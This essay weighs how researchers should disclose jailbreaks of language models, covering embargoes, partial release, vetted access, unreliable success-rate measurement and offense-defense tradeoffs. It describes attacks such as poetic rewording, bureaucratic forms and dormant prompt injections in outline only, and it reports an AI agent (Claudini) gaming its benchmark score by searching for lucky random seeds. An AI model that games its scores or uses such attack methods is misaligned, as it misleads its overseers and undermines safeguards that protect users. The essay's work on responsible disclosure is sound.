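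Institutions may already deal with much of the unilateralist's curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated areas, and he expected future AI to involve all three. For a jailbreak of a closed model, the nearest equivalent to a later trial is the developer's chance to patch it, and publishing first removes that check.

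### Silence before a fix, and afterward

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued for temporarily withholding powerful jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers including OpenAI. They argued that posting a powerful jailbreak openly, for example on social media, is unsafe because people could use it to collect dangerous information from the affected models before anyone patches them. They consider the threat current, citing reports that armed groups and criminals already use jailbreaks.

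Most of their essay, though, is about how companies treat researchers who keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the finder has been accepted into a program and has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers every prompt and finding. The duty to stay silent has no end date. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder can't be sure that the agreement permits warning that competitor.

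People outside these programs may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The cipher researchers reported their attack to Anthropic in April and again in May 2026 but got no meaningful feedback, so they wrote to individual employees whose addresses they had found on research papers, and one answered.

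Such treatment can defeat the purpose of withholding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post on X when the alternative is permanent silence. In the 20-group example, harsh terms make every group more likely to release.

They propose a time limit on secrecy about the finding, but not necessarily about the prompt. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a reasonable period had passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, notify every affected company at once and set the embargo. Anthropic already runs a program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that has no nondisclosure agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing. Supporters of full release would still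 object that outsiders could not reproduce an attack whose prompt stayed secret.

### How withholders answer their critics

Critics fear that withholding will become suppression, and they can cite Bostrom's warning that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the value of what they hide. A company whose model has failed has reasons to prefer silence, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of the failure might later help someone sue the company.

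The usual answer is to set a deadline and take the decision away from the developer. The unilateralist's curse supports this, because it also works in reverse when any one party can block a good action. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company can veto publication, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly doing so, then the chance that at least one blocks it is

$$1 - 0.8^{4} \approx 0.59$$

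A clearinghouse with a fixed embargo removes those vetoes, but it leaves open what to do if the attack still works when the embargo ends. Anyone who would then extend the secrecy indefinitely has not really addressed the fear of suppression.

Another complaint is that "potent" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic says no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity, so it has drafted one for cybersecurity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a finding that one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. A company could also exploit the vagueness by calling a jailbreak dangerous when asking for silence and minor when talking to the press. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, ideally with an independent appeal. Supporters of withholding can also say that some cases are clear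 without a definition. For example, a prompt is potent if it reliably gets nerve agent instructions from a leading model, but not if it only gets the model to swear.

The broadest objection is that the same reasoning would forbid most security research. Exploit code for ordinary software also helps unskilled attackers, can't be recalled and often appears before everyone has installed the patch. Yet Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Those who favor withholding reply that responsible disclosure already includes keeping quiet until a fix is ready. They would also restrict particular prompts and methods but leave researchers free to look for attacks and report that they exist.

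That reply still depends on the premise about very large harms, because the other premises also apply to ordinary exploits. The case for withholding is therefore stronger for a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon than for one that helps find software bugs other tools can find.

Someone could accept all of this and still oppose exceptions. Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, namely that fragile norms of truthful reporting may erode once people allow convenient exceptions. People who favor withholding would have to show that exceptions can stay rare. Biology offers a partial precedent. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice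 on whether to publish them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped against the unilateralist's curse, even though the procedures had no legal force.

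## The case for releasing only part

The biology journals that agreed to screen dangerous papers could ask for changes or reject a paper outright. Some AI researchers take a similar middle course with jailbreaks. They publish the finding and explain why the attack works, but withhold the finished prompt or program.

Supporters of partial release argue that the explanation of a jailbreak and the finished attack help different people. A researcher who knows why a safeguard failed can look for the same weakness in other models and try to design a repair. Someone with little skill who intends to misuse a model has no use for the explanation and wants something to paste or run. If both claims are true, leaving the finished attack out of a paper removes most of its value for misuse while preserving most of its scientific value.

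The Docket researchers, for example, could report that official forms fool the assistant 84% of the time and suggest why, perhaps because its training contained few harmful requests in bureaucratic language. Other developers could then check their own models for the same gap. The researchers would not publish the 84 working forms.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, shows why finished attacks worry people. One fixed string can work for many different requests, so people with little skill could use it on a large scale. Since nobody can patch copies of the model already in circulation, a string that became public would keep working on them indefinitely.

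But some attacks are too simple for researchers to separate the explanation from the attack. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text to each one. Their summary describes the kind of text in one sentence, which is a useful warning to other developers but probably gives a misuser who understands it most of the attack.

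### Ways of holding something back

The simplest form of partial release leaves out the attack strings. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested how well three commercial models resisted jailbreaking over conversations of up to ten turns. It describes the general framings that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but omits the exact wording.

Researchers can also describe an algorithm but leave out the settings and refinements that make it work well. These details can matter a great deal. GCG, for example, performs much better than AutoPrompt because of one small change.

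A sanitized template keeps the structure of an attack but has harmless content. In 2025 Piercosma Bisconti and colleagues in Italy found that chatbots would answer dangerous requests written as poems. According to The Indian Express, the method worked on 31 AI systems. The team left the harmful poems out of their paper and printed one about baking a cake to show the form.

Delay is another option. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, emailed Moonshot on July 27, 2026 about a jailbreak of two Kimi models, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on September 12. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked it for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC's coverage. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended the post, saying the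 company had warned Moonshot and was keeping essential details of the method private.

Mindgard needed both precautions, because delaying publication protects nobody if the developer doesn't use the time to fix the problem. A developer may sometimes have reasons not to fix it. The security company LayerX told Anthropic that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network, and the loophole was still open weeks later when The Indian Express described it. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own networks. In such a case, a researcher who promises to wait for a fix might never be able to publish.

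Researchers can share the withheld material with people they have vetted. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections that lie dormant in a document until something later in the conversation triggers them. They offer the program that generates these attacks to vetted researchers who request it.

With a private test set, nobody outside the testing team needs to see the prompts. The Docket researchers could run their forms against every new model and publish only the scores. This also protects the test, since a developer who had the 84 forms could train a model to refuse exactly those and score well without fixing the weakness. But customers and other researchers have to take the tester's word for the results.

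### The Boundary Point Jailbreaking decision

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, combined several of these methods. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presents a new kind of automated attack that succeeded against safeguards on commercial products. According to its impact statement, the team told the two companies whose systems it had tested about the attack, at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute. The public paper contains no code or attack strings and omits what the team calls "significant algorithmic details".

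The team gave three reasons for publishing the rest:

- The attack exploits basic properties of defenses that rely on classifiers, so no single patch will remove the weakness. People who use such defenses for purposes other than stopping jailbreaks should know about it too.
- The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar already.
- The result shows defenders what to build. They need to monitor many interactions together, because checking each one separately is not enough.

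All three reasons support publishing the idea, even without the code. A company can start monitoring requests in batches without running the attack, though it may struggle to tell whether the monitoring works. The two companies that reproduced the attack can find out much more easily. A smaller developer that relies on the same kind of classifier got the warning but not the means to test its response.

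If the team is right that skilled attackers are close to the same idea, leaving out details will do little to stop them. It will mainly slow down people who would need the paper to get started. That is a reasonable aim, but whether to release only part of the work then depends heavily on how hard the missing parts are to rebuild.

The institute tested this by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper. It concluded that anyone doing so would need substantial further research and development. This is better evidence than an author's guess, because authors already know the missing steps and may misjudge how obvious they are. However, the impact statement omits how many engineers took part, how long they worked and how far they got, which readers need to know to judge how reassuring the check is.

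Suppose five engineers tried and all five failed. Call the true chance that such an engineer succeeds *q*. Five failures in a row have probability $(1-q)^5$, which falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

If five attempts to reconstruct the attack from the published part all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Twenty failures would lower that limit to about 14%. Even a low rate may not be reassuring for a famous paper. If 100 readers try and 5% succeed, five people have the attack, and any of them could post it.

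### What other researchers released

Rich Barton-Cooper faced a similar decision over a universal jailbreak he found in September 2025. He had written a prompt that generates realistic transcripts of AI agents misbehaving, to help train systems that monitor such agents, and he planned to publish it with the rest of his code. In two or three hours, he turned it into a template that could be used with any harmful request, and within days it worked on models from several companies. He published success rates for 23 models and named the broad types of technique involved, all of which were already in the literature, but kept the template private. If he hadn't thought to try the prompt as a jailbreak, he might have released the attack as an ordinary research tool.

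| Case | What the researchers released | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | The central idea, the algorithm in outline and the results | Code, attack strings and significant algorithmic details |
| Bisconti and colleagues' poetry study | The idea of using verse, success rates and a harmless sample poem | The harmful poems |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, conversation logs, scores and a trained attacker model | The exact attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test tasks |
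| Szczepaniak and colleagues | The mechanism, with short examples, and success rates | The dataset, the attack generator and details of attacks on particular products |
| Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak | Success rates by model and the families of technique | The template, and which techniques mattered most |
| Mindgard's Kimi jailbreak | The finding and the models affected | Essential details of the method |

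Owiredu-Ashley's choice is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind partial release. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts because precise templates could help misusers, but releases a model trained to write such prompts. That model was built because ordinary models were poor attackers. In early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, and a misuser asking it for help would meet the same refusals.

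The release may still do little harm. The attacker model succeeded in only 4 of 15 conversations. Training it took about ten hours on a single high-end graphics processor, with examples based largely on public test sets, so a capable misuser could build something similar. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the developers because the framings that worked were already well known. Withholding the exact wording protects very little if the framings were too well known to need a warning, and if the wording does matter, the developers should have received it.

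Szczepaniak and colleagues raise a more serious problem, because they withheld the artifact defenders need most. Three existing detectors caught at most 52.7% of their attacks when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless documents. With no detector in place, the attacks got a test agent to carry out a malicious action 34.3% of the time. Conventional detectors retrained on the generator's output cut that to about 8%, and the team's own detector cut it to 3%. The team attributes the improvement to the training data, which no earlier public dataset supplied.

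Defenders can use a file of attack prompts to train detectors, which counts against the idea that finished attacks mostly help misusers. If a paper describes an attack but withholds the program that generates the prompts, a company with an email assistant would learn that it has a problem, but would need that program, or its own imitation of it, to train a good detector. Vetted access could solve this if the right companies apply and are approved.

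The team also posted the paper before it had finished notifying the affected vendors. The paper names nine commercial agents on which the attacks worked in 43% to 83% of trials. The team is withholding the generator and the product-specific details until every vendor has had time to respond, but anyone can already read how the attack works and which products it affects.

### Bird flu and GPT-2

Biologists and AI developers tried partial release before anyone used it for jailbreaks. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

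The plan depended on getting the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognize dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Nobody found a practical way to do that quickly. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored eventual publication in full. In March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new information about the risks and benefits, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support the revised version of Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

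The reversal shows that publishing the conclusion and sharing the rest privately can fail because nobody has built the private channel. Researchers whose jailbreak affects hundreds of products are in much the same position as the flu scientists. The reversal doesn't show that redaction was wrong in principle, since the board had also changed its view of the risks.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from a small version in February to the full model in November. In August, before the full release, two recent Brown University graduates released their own full-size reconstruction, built with an estimated $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model had never been very dangerous.

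### Can readers rebuild the missing part?

The GPT-2 graduates had a description of the method and had to supply the computing power. A reader of a redacted jailbreak paper may have plenty of computing power but lack a step of the method. How much protection the omission gives depends on what kind of step is missing.

Leaving out a number is probably the weakest protection. If the Docket paper omits how many drafts the program keeps at each round, a reader or an AI coding agent can try ten values and see which works best. Jailbreak Foundry, the system that turns published attack papers into running code, starts from a written description, so a redacted paper gives it less to work with. But an agent that can run an attack and score the result can search for some of the missing details.

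A missing idea is harder to search for than missing settings, and even capable researchers missed GCG. If the institute withheld ideas of that kind, others might take a long time to fill the gaps in its paper. If it mostly withheld settings, the check with human engineers may already overstate how hard the gaps are to fill. The institute could repeat the exercise with coding agents, which would be cheap enough to run many times, and publish the success rate but not the code.

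Anyone who knows the idea behind the poetry study has nearly the whole attack. Bisconti said in the article carried by The Indian Express that poetry is just one of many styles that get a prompt past the guardrails. The first version of the team's paper gives some indication of how much the withheld poems add. Poems that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, while harmful requests that a language model had turned into verse succeeded about 43% of the time. The two groups covered different requests, so the gap is only a rough guide. Still, a misuser who knows the idea and has access to a language model could apparently achieve much of the same success without seeing any of the team's poems.

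Szczepaniak and colleagues' generator may not be hard to imitate either. It fills sentence templates with interchangeable parts, and the paper reports the size of each list: 32 patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 malicious instructions, which make

$$32 \times 10 \times 24 \times 104 = 798{,}720$$

combinations. A programmer could write new lists from the description, though some entries would work less well than the originals. That is bad news for withholding the generator as a way to stop misuse. It is better news for small defenders, who could write their own lists for training a detector.

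How much redaction protects also depends on how hard the target model is to break. Grok 4.5 was easy to break in FAR.AI's tests, and against a model like that, Barton-Cooper's list of technique families gives a misuser a good start even without the template. The list would probably help much less against Claude Fable 5. Redaction therefore protects most when an attack was hard to find, which is also when advocates of withholding see the greatest danger.

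### Replication and the choice of who gets access

Readers cannot fully check an attack they cannot run. *ADVERSA* is a good example because its experiment was small. Owiredu-Ashley ran one conversation for each combination of task and model, and warns against reading the results as stable properties of any model. Four successes in 15 conversations are compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 50%. Another researcher could narrow that range by sending the successful prompts again, perhaps a hundred times each, but the paper leaves those prompts out.

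The material that Owiredu-Ashley did release makes up for some of this. With the logs and the judges' written reasons, readers can check how the judging models scored the conversations. They can also rerun the attacker model, but it would write new prompts, so this would test the general method without confirming that the original jailbreaks worked as reported.

Withholding details hinders replication less when someone independent has already reproduced the result. The companies whose safeguards failed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reproduced the attack. They had good reason to look for a mistake, so their confirmation is strong evidence that the attack works. Other researchers still can't test it against different defenses. An outside laboratory could similarly check results from a private test set by rerunning a sample of the prompts and publishing whether it got the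 same scores.

When part of an attack is withheld, other researchers need access to that part to replicate the work, and the researcher who made the attack usually decides who gets it. Owiredu-Ashley, who worked alone without institutional funding, invites researchers to ask for the full material and offers summaries of the two withheld tasks to "verified AI safety researchers". Szczepaniak and colleagues limit their generator to vetted researchers and defensive work. Neither ethics section includes criteria for verification or vetting. Barton-Cooper accepts requests from AI safety institutes and affected laboratories, and asks applicants for a name, an organization and an intended use. The same doctoral student could therefore pass one of these checks and fail another.

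Individual researchers are also badly placed to vet applicants. They can look up a university email address, but they can't easily tell whether an applicant will store the files safely or pass them on. They may approve people they know and turn away strangers. They also have a conflict of interest, because an applicant who wants to replicate a result may be hoping to show that it was wrong.

Barton-Cooper objects to having to make such decisions alone. The clearinghouse he and Gleave propose could make them instead. It could also publish its criteria, record refusals and let applicants appeal, none of which a single author is likely to do. It would need to be set up before the next dangerous paper arrives, since the flu researchers' experience suggests that organizing private access afterward takes longer than editors and authors will wait.

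## The case that most jailbreak papers are not worth writing

Redacting a paper, vetting applicants and waiting out an embargo are worth the work only if the paper is worth publishing. In April 2025 Javier Rando, then a researcher at ETH Zurich, argued that most jailbreak papers are not. His blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, featured at the machine-learning conference ICLR, advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

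Rando sees jailbreaks as tools for evaluating safeguards. Researchers learned from the first ones that refusal training fails when users manipulate the input. GCG and the early programs that used one language model to attack another were also important, because they exploited models in new ways and at scale. But he thinks much of the later work has gone into slightly raising attack success rates on models already known to be weak. He compares it to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams spent years improving on each other's scores. Few of the improvements in jailbreaks seem to matter, since researchers still test safeguards with the original GCG.

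Suppose a second team replaces Docket's official forms with invoices and gets 89 harmful answers to the same 100 requests, up from 84. Nobody learns of a new way that safeguards fail, and with only 100 requests the extra five could easily be luck.

### Rando's tests for a worthwhile paper

Rando would accept a jailbreak paper that breaks a model or defense whose makers claim it is robust, or one that explores a new kind of system, such as an agent or a model that combines text and images. He would not accept a paper that offers another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, because researchers already know that both work. He would also reject a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because researchers also know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

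*The Attacker Moves Second* passes easily, because it broke defenses that had looked robust in their own papers. The invoice paper fails.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* gives research on buffer overflows as a better example. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, and an attacker can use the excess to take control. After a famous paper explained how to do this, the influential work found different ways to exploit the flaw or built general defenses, such as "stack canaries", values in memory that reveal when an overflow has overwritten them. Academics didn't write hundreds more papers that each described another overflow.

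The comparison leaves out ordinary overflows, which people still report one by one because each affected program needs its own repair. They send the vendor a bug report instead of writing a paper. Researchers could report jailbreak variants to developers in the same way. But Rich Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, so a researcher may sometimes need to write a paper to get any attention.

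### How many papers, and how many ideas?

Surveys show roughly how large the literature is, but not how fast it is growing. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (June 2025) reviewed over 100 studies of attacks and defenses. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) searched for work from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate attack studies or methods, from which it kept 116 distinct attacks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) lists 246 jailbreak papers, not counting 12 that introduced benchmarks. It drew them from four GitHub lists of safety research, which probably miss obscure work.

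These surveys searched in different places and applied different rules, so the rise from about 100 to 271 isn't a growth rate. The drop from 271 to 116 doesn't measure redundancy either, because the screening removed irrelevant studies as well as duplicates.

Sorting attacks by how they work gives better evidence of redundancy. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks dated from October 2023 to December 2025 and classified them by how they disguise the request. Eleven put the request inside a story, role or other context. Another 11 obscure it and get the model to reconstruct it. These two groups roughly match the fictional scenarios and encodings that Rando asked people to stop producing, and they make up 10 of the 15 attacks dated after his post.

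The choice of target models also supports him. *Jailbreak Foundry* picked the most recent OpenAI model in each paper's main results, and for 14 of those 15 later attacks, that was GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. It considered only papers that used one of two standard sets of harmful requests, so its sample may lean toward routine work.

Paper Notes' *LLM Safety*, a digest of research papers, describes a project that extracted about 17,000 "skills" from 32 attack papers and compressed them into about 400 basic components. The project could reconstruct unseen attacks using a few of these components. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how easy it is to produce variants. Timm and colleagues count a combination of techniques as a new variant if it presents the same request in a different data format.

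People who attack models by hand also tend to reuse the same techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzed a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the conversations used impersonation or a fictional scenario.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

A contest over success rates would at least tell researchers which attacks are strongest if every paper measured the same thing. They often don't even allow the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The paper's attack drew 392 answers to each request and put forward the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

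$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers very random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but many published jailbreaks may have worked no better than asking repeatedly.

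The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first under the first judge and last under the second. Of the 50 answers the researchers looked at from one model, 31 were just the request translated back into English.

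Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts two of the attacks got. An attack that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

More careful judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on 330 answers in which the model had not refused outright. The best judge agreed with the humans 95.2% of the time and the weakest 85.5%. More than a third of the answers that the weakest judge called successful were failures according to the human labels. Long conversations are harder to score because the model may give part of what the attacker wants. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the measured success of some attacks of this kind fell sharply when three judges had to agree.

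A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Suppose an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognizes a share *t* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures. On average, it will report a success rate of

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge scoring the attempts is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge marks 90% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 60%. On the second, it marks 76% of successful attempts and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

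Some of the requests are not harmful. The set of 160 includes a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it.

Results also depend on which system researchers attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* reproduced an automated attack called TAP, which succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o but on none to the newer GPT-5.1. Commercial products also often have filters that a bare model lacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly every technique it tested triggered at least one filter.

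### What variants can still teach

Developers need to know whether a fix works against more than the exact attack that prompted it, and they can find out by testing variants. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B fully resisted 15 of the 30 attacks, and the average success rate was 9%, but one attack worked 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 blocked one attack that obscures the request every time, but another attack of the same broad kind succeeded on 94% of requests. The second attack got several attempts per request, which may explain some of the gap, but a developer who had tested only the first would still have badly overestimated the model's resistance to that kind of attack.

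Rando could reply that a shared set of tests would find such gaps without a paper for each variant. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* works this way. It uses existing attacks, and its first release focuses on covering each of eight categories. But a benchmark with one attack per category could easily miss the one that beats GPT-5.1. It needs several per category, and someone has to write them, though that person could contribute them to the benchmark without writing a paper.

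New settings are less contentious because Rando wants people to study them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) surveyed attacks on AI agents. It counted two attacks as distinct only if they differed materially, for example in mechanism or required access, so planting the same malicious instructions in an email or a web page could count as one attack. The survey still found 284 distinct attacks. But research in a new setting can also become repetitive. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) found that research on multi-turn attacks mostly stays within a single conversation and rarely spreads an attack over several sessions.

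Replication also has value, but few replications would pass Rando's tests. *Jailbreak Foundry* matched the published success rates closely on average, but individual rebuilt attacks ranged from 16 points below the original figure to 20 points above it. The typical gap was 5.7 points, which is larger than the invoice paper's five-point improvement. AI agents are also making replication faster. They rebuilt each attack in 28 minutes on average, including eight for which they had only the text of the paper.

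The objection I would give most weight to is that nobody can reliably judge novelty in advance.

GCG was a fairly small change to AutoPrompt, so a strict reviewer might have called it a variant, yet Rando counts it among the methods that mattered. The poems in the Italian study got past the safeguards of many chatbots, even though the method looks like one more way of rewording a request. Rando accepts that researchers tend to overrate their own ideas and suggests that outside reviewers help, but those reviewers would probably have struggled with GCG too.

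Some of Rando's colleagues told him that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. The field's history gives his view some support. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a decade of considerable effort brought slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as making models robust to small changes in their input.

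### When AI agents write the attacks

AI agents can now produce variants of published attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of 33 published attack algorithms, a program that scored new ones, and a fixed amount of computing for each test. The agent repeatedly wrote, tested and revised algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for other systems. The agent's best algorithm got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Other algorithms that the agent developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against a model hardened against prompt injection, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time.

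Most of the gains came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. One design went through 46 versions that differed only in their settings. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, though it suggests that a better setup could produce one. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score, for example by searching for lucky random seeds. This raised the score, but the attack did no better on new requests.

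All this lowers the value of one more hand-made variant. *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with older ones that an agent has tuned, since a comparison with untuned attacks can make a small idea look important. A researcher who finds a new kind of weakness still contributes something the agents did not. The experiment covered only white-box attacks with a precise numerical score, and agents may do less well where success is harder to measure.

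The agents did much worse when they started with only GCG, even with internet access. Published variants are therefore useful for building automated attacks, including attacks by people who intend harm. One more variant may add little to a library of 33, and researchers could test this by removing one method at a time and rerunning the agent.

### What this means for release

Rando's complaint is mainly about wasted effort, but it also bears on what to release. If the invoice paper teaches almost nothing, even a small risk of misuse is a reason not to publish its code. The risk is probably small, because anyone who wants to misuse the assistant can already use Docket. It is larger if Docket left out its forms, because a full release of the invoice version would then give misusers much the same attack.

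A variant can also be more useful to misusers than to researchers. A reworded prompt that gets a patched jailbreak working again fails Rando's tests, but misusers can still use it. Whoever finds it could send it to the developer and add it to a private test set, which would provide most of the defensive benefit without a paper.

The papers Rando does want may be the riskiest to release in full. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied real conversations and disputed the idea of an escalating arms race between attackers and defenders. It warned that academics could upset the current balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than those already in use, which might cause widespread harm before defenses caught up. If researchers took Rando's advice, they would write fewer jailbreak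 papers, but a larger share of those papers would need a careful decision about release.

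## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Even if researchers wrote fewer attack papers, they would still have to judge whether each one helps defenders more than misusers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what that judgment depends on. They took the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it describes how easy attacking is compared with defending, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a paper could help misusers more than defenders and still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

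### What the balance depends on

To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers could get the knowledge even if nobody published it, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They call this "counterfactual possession". Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe want them to leave this out and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each of the 20 groups that have the Docket attack could excuse releasing it by pointing to the other 19.

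Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand the research, and on how much skill or money they would have to add. Defensive knowledge can help them too, since a detector's design shows them what to avoid.

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. The idea behind Docket would be most useful to someone who could almost have invented it. The code would be most useful to less skilled people, because experts could write it themselves from the paper.

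Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Beyond that, Shevlane and Dafoe ask three things:

- How many more people would work on a solution after publication?
- Does a good solution exist, or is the weakness part of how the system fundamentally works?
- Can one organization impose the solution centrally, or do many people each have to adopt it?

The size of the possible harm raises the stakes without deciding which side gains.

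### Why they doubted the software precedent

In the debate over GPT-2, people who favored openness drew heavily on software security. One of the Brown graduates who rebuilt the model told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back for several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand in every building that used one. The researcher came from computer security and was following that field's customs, but locksmiths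 called this irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the lock problem because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Software might be able to detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe also thought large technology companies were likely to discover many of these risks themselves, and so would learn less from publication. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

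But their examples were fake text and fake voices, and a jailbreak is more like a software flaw. It affects an identifiable product, and the product's developer can change it. The comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, though some flaws stay secret for years | Likely for a weak model, much less so for a strong one | More likely, because attackers can study the model's internals |
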